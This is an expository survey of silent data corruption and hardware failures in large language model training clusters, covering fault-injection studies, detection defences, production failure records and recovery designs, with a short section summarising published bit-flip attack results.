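The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number. Developers train many language models in *bfloat16*, a format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent sets the scale of the number, as the power of ten does in scientific notation. Flipping a fraction bit changes a number by at most half its value. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 or more, depending on the bit, and the reverse flip divides it by the same factor.

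Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested each bit position in turn. They trained a 60-million-parameter language model for 1,000 steps on one GPU and, in one step out of ten, flipped a bit in the inputs to some of its matrix multiplications. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flipping the bits that change a number by a factor of 256 or 65,536 raised the final loss, and flipping any of the three bits above them led to NaN.

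Errors in the backward pass did far more damage than errors in the forward pass. The overall size of the gradients is normally about 2 in this model, but some backward errors raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. More frequent errors also did more damage. When errors occurred in one sensitive part of the backward pass at every step, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38. It was 4.77 with errors in one step in ten and 4.33 with errors in one in a hundred. With errors in one step in a thousand, it was 4.30, the same as without errors.

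In longer runs with models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, Altenbernd and colleagues inserted a fault about once every 100 steps and kept it active for one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the models were 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind fault-free models, so each fault had set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

A worn or badly made circuit can keep producing errors for the rest of a run. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied such permanent defects in *LLM-PRISM*. They simulated the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU in detail, fixed single points in them at 0 or 1, and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then carried out 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models (124 million and 355 million parameters), replaying the patterns that the chip's own protections had missed. In each run, one of the 16 GPUs had a defect that caused errors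 in 0.1% to 100% of the steps.

The table gives the outcomes for the smaller model in three number formats. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Tyagi and colleagues counted a run as unharmed if its final perplexity was within 1% of normal.

| Number format | Unharmed | Perplexity changed by over 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
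| Bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Most runs finished, but some ended with much worse perplexity. Among FP16 runs with errors in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs reached 192 or more. Tyagi and colleagues rank formats by how far the perplexity of finished runs strayed from normal, so they rank FP8 as the most resilient even though it crashed most often. An operator may well agree with them, since a crash loses the work since the last good checkpoint, while a silently damaged model may go into use. They attribute the crashes to the narrower range of numbers that the smaller formats cover, but this does not explain the crashes in bfloat16, which covers a wider range than FP16.

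In some runs the loss jumped and then recovered, and in others it looked normal throughout even though the parameters drifted away. Models from both kinds of run scored somewhat lower than healthy ones on two language tests. Ma and colleagues saw no such decline on most of their servers, perhaps because they fine-tuned an already good model, whereas Tyagi and colleagues trained theirs from scratch with a persistent defect.

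The studies also disagree about the forward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found errors there among the most dangerous, with crash rates of about 60%, while Altenbernd and colleagues found them mostly harmless. The size of the errors may explain the disagreement. Altenbernd and colleagues changed single inputs in a small part of the GPU, whereas a defect injected in *LLM-PRISM* could corrupt a whole row or block of results at once.

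In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied which errors fade and which persist. They resumed training two models with about 130 million parameters from a checkpoint and, in 1% of the steps, corrupted 100,000 numbers in one layer. For each part of the layer, they recorded the largest rise in loss during the run and the rise that remained at the end. They compared both with the differences between repeated healthy runs.

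The errors that caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss mostly faded, while those that lasted often caused only small jumps. In a language model's attention blocks, numbers called *queries* and *keys* determine how much each word draws on every other word, and *values* carry the content. Corrupted values caused a large disturbance that later steps repaired. Corrupted queries and keys barely moved the loss at first, because attention converts them into shares between 0 and 1, which hides their size. But the model then learned from the wrong words, and the damage remained at the end of the run. The location of the error mattered much less in the backward pass.

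### How one wrong number reaches every machine

Suppose 1,000 machines run a synchronous training job, each with its own copy of the model, and the correct gradient for one parameter is 0.00001 on all of them. On one machine, an exponent bit flips and multiplies this gradient by 65,536, to about 0.66.

At the end of the backward pass, the machines average their gradients so that every copy of the model makes the same adjustment. The average is now about 0.00067, or 67 times the correct value. Averaging has made the error 1,000 times smaller but has also spread it to all 1,000 machines. Their copies still match, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

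The optimiser then carries the error into later steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average *m* of each gradient *g* and a running average *v* of its square. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, each step updates them as follows:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

The parameter moves by an amount proportional to *m*/√*v*. If the gradient was steady before the error, this ratio was 1. The corrupted gradient raises it to 3.2, so the parameter moves more than three times as far as it should, and it keeps overshooting in the following steps. After about 40 steps, *m* has almost returned to normal but *v* is still too high, so the parameter moves at less than half its normal speed until nearly 400 steps after the error.

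At 0.95, a common choice for language models, *v* recovers within about 150 steps. This may partly explain why Pei and colleagues found clear damage on six of their 12 servers at 0.999 and on none at 0.95, although they attribute the difference to training being less stable in general at 0.999.

An error in the forward pass corrupts the predictions, and the backward pass then computes wrong gradients from them for many parameters at once. Those gradients also go into the average. In *LLM-PRISM*, forward-pass errors did much more harm than errors in a parameter's own gradient, which the averaging and Adam's *m* mostly smoothed out.

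Most developers limit the damage from large gradients by *clipping*, which means that if the overall size of the gradients exceeds a threshold, they multiply every gradient by the threshold divided by that size. Altenbernd and colleagues found that if corruption makes the overall size infinite, the multiplier is zero and clipping sets every gradient to zero. In a cluster, all the machines would lose their work for that step, and the optimiser would update the parameters using only the old averages in *m*.

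Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, so they reasoned about how errors would spread through a cluster but did not test it. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a real case at ByteDance in which silent data corruption (SDC) made the gradients and loss of a training job on about 10,000 GPUs jump. If a checkpoint contains corrupted parameters, restarting from it brings the error back, so the operator also has to find out when the corruption began.

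### Comparing the defences

The simplest defence is to monitor metrics that summarise the whole run. The loss is a poor choice, since one of the servers that Ma and colleagues tested made errors constantly while its loss looked normal. Alarms for NaN or infinite values are not enough either, because Lei and colleagues found that most silent data corruption incidents at ByteDance did not trigger them.

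Altenbernd and colleagues instead monitor the size of the optimiser's parameter updates and repeat a step if this size jumps. In their tests, this brought the final loss back to normal for all three model sizes. However, the test conditions favoured the method. The inserted errors were of kinds with especially strong effects, and none occurred during the repeated steps, although a real defect might well cause another error there.

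Other defences check individual computations. When a computer multiplies two matrices, C = AB, it can verify the result with a *checksum*. The row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. For *n* × *n* matrices, the check takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for the multiplication itself. But rounding in bfloat16 also makes the two sides differ slightly, which can hide real errors or cause false alarms. Ma and colleagues could not reliably detect silent data corruption (SDC) with checksums on their defective servers. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the defects lay outside the matrix multiplication circuits.

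Lei and colleagues built a more successful version called AEGIS. It computes the checksums at higher precision and, if one looks suspicious, repeats the calculation later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle. In 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's training, AEGIS found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and other methods found only one more incident. This is stronger evidence than any test with inserted errors, though there may have been incidents that every method missed.

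Xia and colleagues check for errors only where their experiments showed a need. They compute the queries and keys twice, because errors there persist and are hard to detect, and use a monitor that needs less computation for the rest of the forward pass. For the backward pass, they multiply all gradients by 2¹⁵ and divide by the same number before the optimiser uses them. Small numbers tend to have zeros in the critical exponent bits, and flipping a zero to a one there makes the number much larger. After the multiplication, more of these bits are ones, and flipping a one to a zero makes the number smaller, which does little harm.

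A third approach is to do all the work twice and compare the results, which would normally double the computation. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, reduces the extra work by using a repetition that already takes place. To save memory, large training jobs often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. *SpareTrain* compares the two sets of results and does much of the remaining duplicate work while GPUs are idle. A permanent defect could produce the same wrong answer both times if the same circuit does the work. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues suggest a spare machine that repeats the work of a different machine at each step. But with 1,000 machines, it would check each one only once every 1,000 steps.

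After an alarm, the operator has to find the faulty GPU, or it will corrupt the job again. Manufacturers supply test programs for this, but Lei and colleagues report that they find only about 70% of faulty GPUs, because some defects appear only with certain inputs. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes a tool that replays the exact job and data that led to the failure. ByteDance has used it to deal with 40 incidents.

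| Defence | What it catches | What it can miss | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching summary figures | Errors that disturb the whole update | Small errors with lasting effects | About 1% of running time according to Altenbernd and colleagues, 11% to 12% according to Xia and colleagues |
| Checking selected computations | Small errors in the parts it checks | Errors elsewhere | 0.86% for AEGIS, 1.7% to 6.8% for TrainSDC |
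| Doing all the work twice | Any error that differs between the two runs | A defect that repeats the same error | 3% to 14% for SpareTrain |
| Finding the faulty GPU | The source of an error that has already occurred | Defects that stay inactive during the test | More than 8 hours to find one GPU with standard tests |

The two measurements of the time added by watching summary figures differ more than tenfold, although Xia and colleagues were testing the method of Altenbernd and colleagues. Xia and colleagues processed less data in each step, so any fixed delay per step would have taken up a larger share of the time. They also found the method less effective. When each fault corrupted only ten numbers, the method removed about 40% of the lasting rise in loss.

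TrainSDC kept the final loss within 0.001 of a healthy run, even when each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers and unprotected training failed completely. But its designers chose the faults for this comparison, and like Altenbernd and colleagues, they inserted no errors into the repeated steps. Its lower-overhead monitor, used alone, caught only 35% of the errors that corrupted ten numbers in one model and 15% in the other. AEGIS therefore has the best record for large clusters, while SpareTrain covers more of the computation for operators who can accept its overhead.

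### Faults in deployed models

A model's parameters do not change while it is in use, so errors do not build up as they do in training. A wrong calculation affects a single answer, but a language model bases each word on the ones before it, so one wrong word can cause errors in the rest of that answer. A flipped bit in the stored parameters can affect every answer until the operator reloads the model.

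Several studies from 2026 insert *soft errors*, which are temporary bit flips from causes such as radiation or unstable voltage. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) inserts them at the level of single GPU instructions. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) follows errors through the stages in which a language model produces an answer. An error from a single flipped bit can spread through these stages and change the model's prediction, but its effect is hard to trace because language models often give different answers even without a fault.

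*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) flips several bits in a language model's parameters at once to imitate faults in an accelerator's on-chip memory. The possible effects it lists include incoherent text, a gradual change of meaning and a sudden breakdown. Users would notice incoherent text or a breakdown, but a fluent false statement is more dangerous because nobody could distinguish it from those that language models make on healthy hardware.

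*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, with more than 13 million runs. According to a summary by Altenbernd and colleagues, random bit flips reduced output quality more than researchers had expected, and larger models were no more resilient than smaller ones.

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues studied bit flips in image-recognition chips. In one example, a single flipped bit made a network classify a truck as a bird. A self-driving car that made this mistake might not brake in time, so a rare error that may be tolerable in a chatbot could be fatal in a car.

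A driving system takes new images and recalculates its plan many times a second, so a wrong classification can cause an accident only if it coincides with a situation in which even a brief mistake is dangerous. In *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) looked for such cases by injecting faults into driving software from Nvidia and Baidu in simulated traffic. Several weeks of random fault injection produced no dangerous case. They then trained a statistical model to predict which faults would be dangerous in which situations, injected those faults, and found 561 safety-critical ones in less than four hours.

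These chips and driving systems are now old, and the numbers would be different today. The result still matters for testing, because a manufacturer that ran only the random trials might have concluded that hardware faults were no danger to the car.

### Random and deliberately chosen bit errors

An attacker who can change a model's parameters can search for harmful errors rather than rely on chance, and so can a well-designed safety test. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) compared random and chosen bit flips in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million bits of parameters. Flipping 100 random bits reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while flipping 13 chosen bits reduced it from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing.

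The effect of a bit flip again depends on the number format. ResNet-18's parameters were 8-bit integers in this experiment, so a single flip could change each of them only by a limited amount. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point parameters, where a flip in the exponent can change the value far more. In most of them, one well-chosen flip destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy. They estimated that 40% to 50% of the parameters had a bit whose flip would remove more than 10% of the accuracy. If each of these parameters has one such bit out of 32, a random flip has only about a 1.4% chance of hitting one.

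Language models have the same weakness. In *GenBFA*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) flipped three chosen bits in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Its score on a broad knowledge test dropped from 67.3% to zero.

Random trials cannot rule out such weak points. Suppose a developer flips one random bit of ResNet-18, measures the accuracy, restores the bit and repeats this 1,000 times without finding any serious damage. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 bits are dangerous on their own. But that could still be about 280,000 of the model's 93 million bits. This may be good enough for accidents, because a random fault will probably miss those bits, but it does not rule out an attack that needs only one of them. The trials also don't test combinations, such as the 13 bits that disabled ResNet-18.

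### Why injected faults do not give real fault rates

Fault injection measures how much damage a fault does once it has occurred, but the experimenters decide how often faults occur. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their rates as a stress test, well above those that companies have reported. In the final comparison by Xia and colleagues, a fault occurred in 813 of 814 steps. The share of unharmed runs in *LLM-PRISM* also depends on the choice of rates. Errors in 1% of steps or fewer did no measurable harm to the final perplexity, so more trials at low rates would have raised the share.

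Inserted errors also follow simpler patterns than real defects. *LLM-PRISM* randomly selects the steps in which a defect acts. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and the result was wrong only once. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication that produced errors only for some ranges of input numbers. A defect like this might cause no errors for months and then corrupt many steps in a row when the data or the model changes.

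Experiments on defective machines do not solve this problem, because they include only machines that failed a test. A machine whose defect appears only in real training jobs may pass the test and be left out.

The fault rate can matter far more than the damage per fault. Altenbernd and colleagues lost 30 to 40 steps of progress per fault, which adds up to about a third of the run at one fault every 100 steps. Google estimated that silent data corruption (SDC) affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. A job that takes ten seconds per step and has one fault a week completes about 60,000 steps between faults, so the same loss per fault is less than 0.1% of its progress.

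## Failure records from large training clusters

Real fault rates have to come from the logs of working clusters, and several companies have published theirs since 2024. Most of these records count *interruptions*, which are unplanned stops of a training job.

### How operators find the cause of a failure

A job's own log usually records only a symptom of a failure. The GPUs in a large job exchange results through Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, and a GPU reports a timeout if an exchange has not finished after several minutes. Kokolis and colleagues point out that this GPU may be working perfectly. A network link may have failed, or another GPU may never have joined the exchange because it was still loading data or the user's program had a bug.

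Meta's research clusters run *health checks*, small programs that test each server's GPUs, network links and storage connections every five minutes. If a check finds a serious fault, such as a GPU that no longer responds, the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to servers) removes the server at once and restarts its jobs elsewhere. If the fault is minor, the scheduler removes the server after its current job ends.

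Kokolis and colleagues blamed a failed job on hardware if a check had found a fault during the job's last ten minutes or in the five minutes after it ended. One broken part often triggers several checks, so they used rules of thumb to choose the most likely cause. Some servers stopped responding before any check could identify a fault, so those failures have no recorded cause.

With this method, the recorded failure rate depends partly on what the checks test. In spring 2024, Meta added a check for lost storage connections, which soon became one of the main recorded causes of failure on the larger cluster. The fault had probably occurred before then without being recorded.

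*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) distinguishes *explicit* failures, in which error messages identify the faulty machine, from *implicit* failures, in which the job hangs, slows down or produces strange results without a clear signal. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) gives ByteDance's totals for three months as 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures, so about one in seven was implicit. That is about one failure of either kind every three minutes. No single run could make progress at that rate, so the totals almost certainly cover many jobs across ByteDance's platform.

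When a job hangs, the operator has to find one bad server among thousands. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool for this at Meta that collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. It first finds which exchange is holding up the job, then which GPU the others in that exchange are waiting for. They tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in jobs of several hundred GPUs, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

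### From Meta's research clusters to Llama 3

Kokolis and colleagues studied 4 million jobs over 11 months on two clusters with a total of 24,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs (released in 2020). On the larger cluster, hardware failures ended only 0.2% of the jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of all GPU time, because large jobs fail most often. Checkpoints saved most of the failed jobs' work. The mean time between failures was 47.7 days for jobs on eight GPUs and was projected to be 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384.

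Meta's Llama 3 training run can be used to check that projection, since it used up to 16,384 GPUs, though of a newer model, the H100. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. The projection was therefore too pessimistic for this run, but by less than a factor of two. A projection based on the failure rate of Meta's smaller research cluster would have been one interruption every five hours.

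Kokolis and colleagues counted only infrastructure failures, whereas the Llama 3 total also includes bugs in the training software. Meta attributed 78% of the interruptions to hardware, so hardware stopped the run about every four hours. Meta blamed six of the interruptions on silent data corruption (SDC). *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) later used the 78% share in its simulations.

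These figures can change when other papers repeat them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports that Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That rate gives 466 interruptions over 54 days rather than 419, so it probably includes planned maintenance stops. The paper also counts software bugs as hardware failures.

Counting one job's interruptions also misses the effects on other jobs. On Meta's research clusters, a high-priority job that restarts after a failure can take machines from lower-priority jobs. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times. On the larger cluster, displaced jobs accounted for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures.

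### Causes of interruption on 32,000 GPUs

The most detailed published table of causes comes from Salpekar and colleagues, who recorded 678 interruptions of a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Recorded cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices (parts attached to the server's internal data connection) | 122 | 18.0% |
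| NCCL timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| GPU computing circuits | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Faults in the operating system's core | 39 | 5.8% |
| Server reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 8 | 1.2% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% |
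| Server memory, cooling and temperature sensors | 5 | 0.7% |

The 678 interruptions correspond to about 74 days of training at the reported rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server. On the same assumption, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so the rate had since fallen by roughly 40%. Effective training time was 95% to 97% with about nine interruptions a day, so each interruption took up five to eight minutes on average.

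Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware, the same share as for Llama 3. The table rows that name a piece of hardware add up to only 60%, or 65% with the numerical errors, so the 78% must also include some of the timeouts, reboots, operating-system faults or maintenance stops. Even the hardware rows include some software problems, such as the firmware bug in the storage drives.

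The main causes of failure had changed since an earlier version of the job. Faulty computing circuits had been the most common cause, but they fell to fourth after Meta fixed specific faults and quickly removed malfunctioning GPUs. PCIe problems, once negligible, rose to second. An operator who chose spare parts based on the earlier ranking would therefore have stocked the wrong ones.

Memory became the leading cause partly because other faults declined, but newer GPUs may also have more memory errors. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a production study in which an H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100. The paper suggests that the H100's larger memory may explain this. The H100s in the study had 2.4 times as much memory as the A100s (96 gigabytes versus 40), so they still had about a third more errors per gigabyte. The cause of that remaining difference is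 unclear.

Automated systems handled many of the interruptions in Meta's job, but people often had to investigate the 37 numerical failures, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. Some failures produced NaN values, and tests of the model revealed silent corruption in others. The engineers traced all 37 to seven of roughly 4,000 servers.

### How often silent corruption occurs in production

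These records can be used to estimate the rate of silent data corruption, counting only the cases that somebody noticed. A *GPU-hour* is one GPU running for an hour. The table compares the two Meta runs with the ByteDance training on which Lei and colleagues tested their detector, AEGIS. The GPU-hours for the Meta runs are estimates that assume each server had eight GPUs and all of them were in constant use.

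| Record | GPU-hours | Incidents | Incidents per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 21 million | 6 | 0.3 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 57 million | 37 | 0.7 |
| ByteDance, with AEGIS | 35 million | 19 | 0.5 |

The rates are surprisingly close, given that the companies use different software and detection methods. At these rates, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have roughly one detected incident a day. Google estimates one incident every week or two for its Gemini models, which is similar to the Llama 3 figure of one every nine days, but converting it to the same unit requires the number of chips.

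The rates agree less closely if one counts faulty machines instead of incidents. AEGIS found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one per 2.7 million. Meta's seven faulty servers work out to one per 8 million. ByteDance may have had worse hardware, but AEGIS also checks the arithmetic while the job runs, so it can catch errors that would never have caused an interruption and that Meta's table would leave out. The true rate is therefore probably higher than any of these figures, by an unknown amount.

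The records of Meta's research clusters cover far more computing, over 150 million GPU-hours, but Kokolis and colleagues did not analyse silent corruption, noting only that users rarely complained about it. If the rates in the table also applied to those older GPUs, the clusters would have had about 40 to 100 incidents. The users were running experiments, and some may have blamed strange results on their own code.

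### Restart, reset or replace

After a hardware error, the operator has to decide whether to keep the machine. Kim and colleagues call a failure *hardware-operable* if training can resume on the same servers and GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. They call all other hardware failures *fatal*, although some of these need only a reset.

Nvidia's GPU driver reports many faults as numbered codes. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, used these codes to sort the failures in a cluster of 504 GPUs. The table also lists the cases in which a GPU needs replacing.

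| What the operator has to do | Typical fault |
|---|---|
| Restart the training program | A memory error that the GPU has confined to one program |
| Reset the GPU | An error on the fast links between GPUs, or a GPU control processor that stops responding |
| Reboot the server | A GPU that has dropped off the server's internal connection |
| Replace the GPU | Memory with too many permanent defects, or a GPU that the server no longer recognises |

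A memory error often needs only a restart because modern GPUs can isolate the damage. The program using the faulty memory crashes, the driver blocks off the affected area, and the rest of the GPU remains usable. A restart also fixes the problem when a brief network outage leaves programs waiting forever, even after the connection returns.

Estimates of the share of failures that need only a restart differ widely. Kim and colleagues cite 22.7% for 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% for a study on 256 GPUs. The sources may have counted different kinds of failure. The share also depends on how the operator responds to failures, since an operator that immediately removes every suspicious server seldom tries a restart alone and so records few successful ones.

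A reset doesn't always fix the underlying problem. In Lablup's cluster, one server failed on 20 October, 9 November and 29 November 2025. The first two failures involved the links between its GPUs, and in the third, a GPU's control processor stopped responding. The driver can also fail to report that a GPU is wearing out. On another GPU, the hardware had replaced 254 faulty rows of memory with spare ones, most of them after a sudden increase in late October. Nvidia says operators can ignore this kind of correctable error, and the driver never reported a fault. The server eventually stopped recognising the GPU, and the operators replaced it.

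Lablup also compared automatic restarts with manual ones. The software usually tried again after 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts in 12 series, and 4 of the series (33%) got training running again, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours without. This is weak evidence, because there were only 12 series and nobody assigned failures to the two methods at random. The job needed 60 of the cluster's 63 servers, so trying again could not help when more than three were unhealthy.

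### Restarting on the same hardware

A conventional restart wastes time even when the hardware survives, because the new training program has to set up its connections, load a checkpoint and repeat the work done since that checkpoint. Kim and colleagues measured 88 seconds per recovery on 64 A100 GPUs, using a fast method that keeps checkpoints in memory and spare machines ready. Setup and loading took 35 seconds, and repeated work took 53.

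Their system, Leto, avoids most of these steps by keeping what the job needs on the same machine. A separate program holds the model's parameters and the optimiser's data in memory, so they survive if the training program crashes. A second copy of the training program, the *shadow*, has already set up its connections on the same GPUs and takes over after a crash. If the main program runs short of GPU memory, the shadow releases its share and has to repeat part of its setup later.

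The surviving data could still be damaged or incomplete. Leto stores extra information in the server's ordinary memory that it can use to reconstruct a limited number of lost memory pages. It also divides each update of the model into small pieces and records which ones are complete. If the crash interrupts an update, the new program continues from the last complete piece, so the model ends up exactly as it would have without the failure.

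In tests on up to 72 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing system Kim and colleagues compared it with. It raised the share of productive time by up to 13.7 percentage points, but Kim and colleagues caused a failure every ten minutes. At the failure rate of Meta's less reliable research cluster, nine servers with 72 GPUs in total would have a failure only about once every 17 days, so faster recovery would add little productive time.

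Leto could still be worthwhile for very large jobs. Kokolis and colleagues projected that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail every 14 minutes. If each conventional recovery takes 88 seconds, and Leto makes recovery four times faster but works only for the 22.7% of failures that need no reset or repair, it would save about 2% of the elapsed time, or about 6% with the 73% estimate. In a simulation of a cluster this size, Kim and colleagues found over 95% productive time, but they assumed that a failure that leaves the hardware operable occurs every ten minutes, so the result is weak evidence about failures that do need new hardware.

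### Letting healthy machines continue

When a machine does need repair, a job can be designed to continue without it. In Salpekar and colleagues' 12-replica design, only the replica with the failed GPU restarts.

Meta chose this design because full restarts take longer as jobs grow. Finding replacement machines took up to five minutes, unless Meta kept a few in reserve. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step.

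The difficulty with replicas is bringing a repaired one back without stopping the others. Suppose the healthy replicas are about to train step 100. While they train, the returning replica copies their state from the end of step 99. All the replicas then add up their gradients, with the returning one contributing zeros because it did no training in this step. It receives the same total as the others and makes the same update, so they all begin step 101 with identical models.

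Because a returning replica copies its state from a healthy one, the job rarely needs the checkpoints on disk. It saves a checkpoint only every 100 steps, or about every half hour. If an event stopped all the replicas at once, such as a failure of the service that coordinates them, the job could still lose up to about half an hour of work.

While a replica is missing, each step uses less training data, which might make the finished model worse. Salpekar and colleagues tested this by training smaller models on 256 GPUs and removing up to three replicas at a time, in some cases for 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more after a removal but later returned to normal, and the models' scores on coding and other tests did not noticeably drop. Reducing the learning rate while replicas were missing made the fluctuations smaller. They could do only one short run at full scale, so the evidence that quality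 would not drop on 98,000 GPUs is indirect.

Google uses a similar approach for Gemini. Salpekar and colleagues quote Google as saying that training now continues automatically with fewer groups of its TPU chips after a local failure. The quoted statement gives no further details.

New hardware may make this kind of isolation harder. To train large models efficiently, developers split each layer of the model across a group of closely connected GPUs, and one failure can make the whole group unusable. These groups used to have eight GPUs, but Nvidia's newer systems connect up to 72. Arfeen and colleagues calculated that in a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs with groups of 64, the failure of 0.1% of the GPUs (32), each in a different group, would make 2,048 GPUs unusable, or about 6% of the cluster.

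Arfeen and colleagues then simulated failures at the rate of the Llama 3 run, with hardware repairs that took three to five days. The simulated cluster spent 81% of the time with more than 0.1% of its GPUs out of order. They propose that a damaged group continue with its remaining GPUs, for example 62 of 64, and process less data. In their simulations, this kept the loss of training speed to about 3% even with many failures. Giving the remaining GPUs extra power reduced the loss to below 1%, but that would need racks with better power supply and cooling.

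### Slow machines

A machine can also delay a job without stopping it. In synchronous training, every GPU waits for the slowest one at each step. Borrill describes a connection inside a server that can fall back to less than a tenth of its normal speed without reporting an error. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, call such cases *gray failures* and cite research in which those caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

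Slow machines may waste more time than interruptions do. Lablup cites two studies of the delays they cause. Wu and colleagues studied clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs and found that 59% of large jobs had slow machines and took 35% longer on average. Lin and colleagues found that delays of this kind wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, but attributed most of the delays to uneven division of the work rather than faulty hardware.

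Effective training time does not include the loss from slow machines, because it counts slow progress the same as fast progress. A job that runs at half speed all day without stopping scores 100%. Meta's 95% to 97% on 32,000 GPUs shows that the job lost little time to interruptions, but it could have lost more to slow machines.

Ferrero and colleagues propose software that measures the speed of each exchange between GPUs during training and reroutes the data if a connection stays slow. In simulations, this made training up to five times faster than with fixed routes. They have tested the complete system only on two servers with eight GPUs in total.

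The operators of Lablup's cluster could not measure the speed of each training step, so they noticed slow servers only by comparing whole runs. They excluded some servers repeatedly for this reason. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, and at least two of the three were slow rather than broken.

The same cluster also had a long delay that would not appear in a table of interruptions. Starting a job on 60 servers took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, although tests on two to four servers had shown no major problem. All 60 servers were sending many small requests to the storage system at once, which overloaded the part that keeps track of files. Engineers from five organisations had to compare their measurements to find the cause. After they changed how the job divided its files and adjusted the storage system, the job started in less than eight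 minutes.

### Comparing one operator's record with another's

Even for one cluster, the failure rate depends on what the operator counts. Lablup recorded 17 failure events in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. Counting each server failure separately gives 21 failures, a rate of 6.1, and counting the periods of downtime they caused gives 14, a rate of 4.0. The rate is also uncertain because of chance. A cluster with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 8 could plausibly have had 17 events in 55 days. Meta's rates of 3.8 for the Llama 3 run and 6.5 for the larger research cluster are within this range, so we can't tell from these data whether Lablup's cluster was more or less reliable than those two. The smaller research cluster and the job on 32,000 GPUs, both at about 2.3, are below the range, so Lablup's cluster probably failed more often than they did, unless the difference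 comes from what each operator counted.

Shares by cause are even harder to compare. Memory errors made up 38.9% of the failures in one of ByteDance's records, whereas the largest identified group in Lablup's was errors on the links between GPUs, at 29.4%. Lablup relied mainly on the GPU driver's error codes, which do not cover network cards or optical cables. These codes identified the faulty server and the time in only 10 of Lablup's 21 failures. Four of the others were slow servers, and four had no known cause.

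Operators also sort failures by the part that stopped working, not by the reason it stopped. Meta's table has no row for operator mistakes, power cuts or attacks. If servers crashed because an engineer installed the wrong driver or an intruder crashed them deliberately, the interruptions might appear under software bugs or reboots in either case. The table therefore does not show what share of the interruptions were accidents, although the large number of memory and PCIe faults makes it likely that most were.

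All of these records come from companies describing their own systems, usually in papers presenting a solution they built. Lablup, for example, makes the software whose automatic restarts it evaluated. The raw counts often make the hardware look bad, so this is no reason to distrust them. But a company with an unusually poor record has little reason to publish it.

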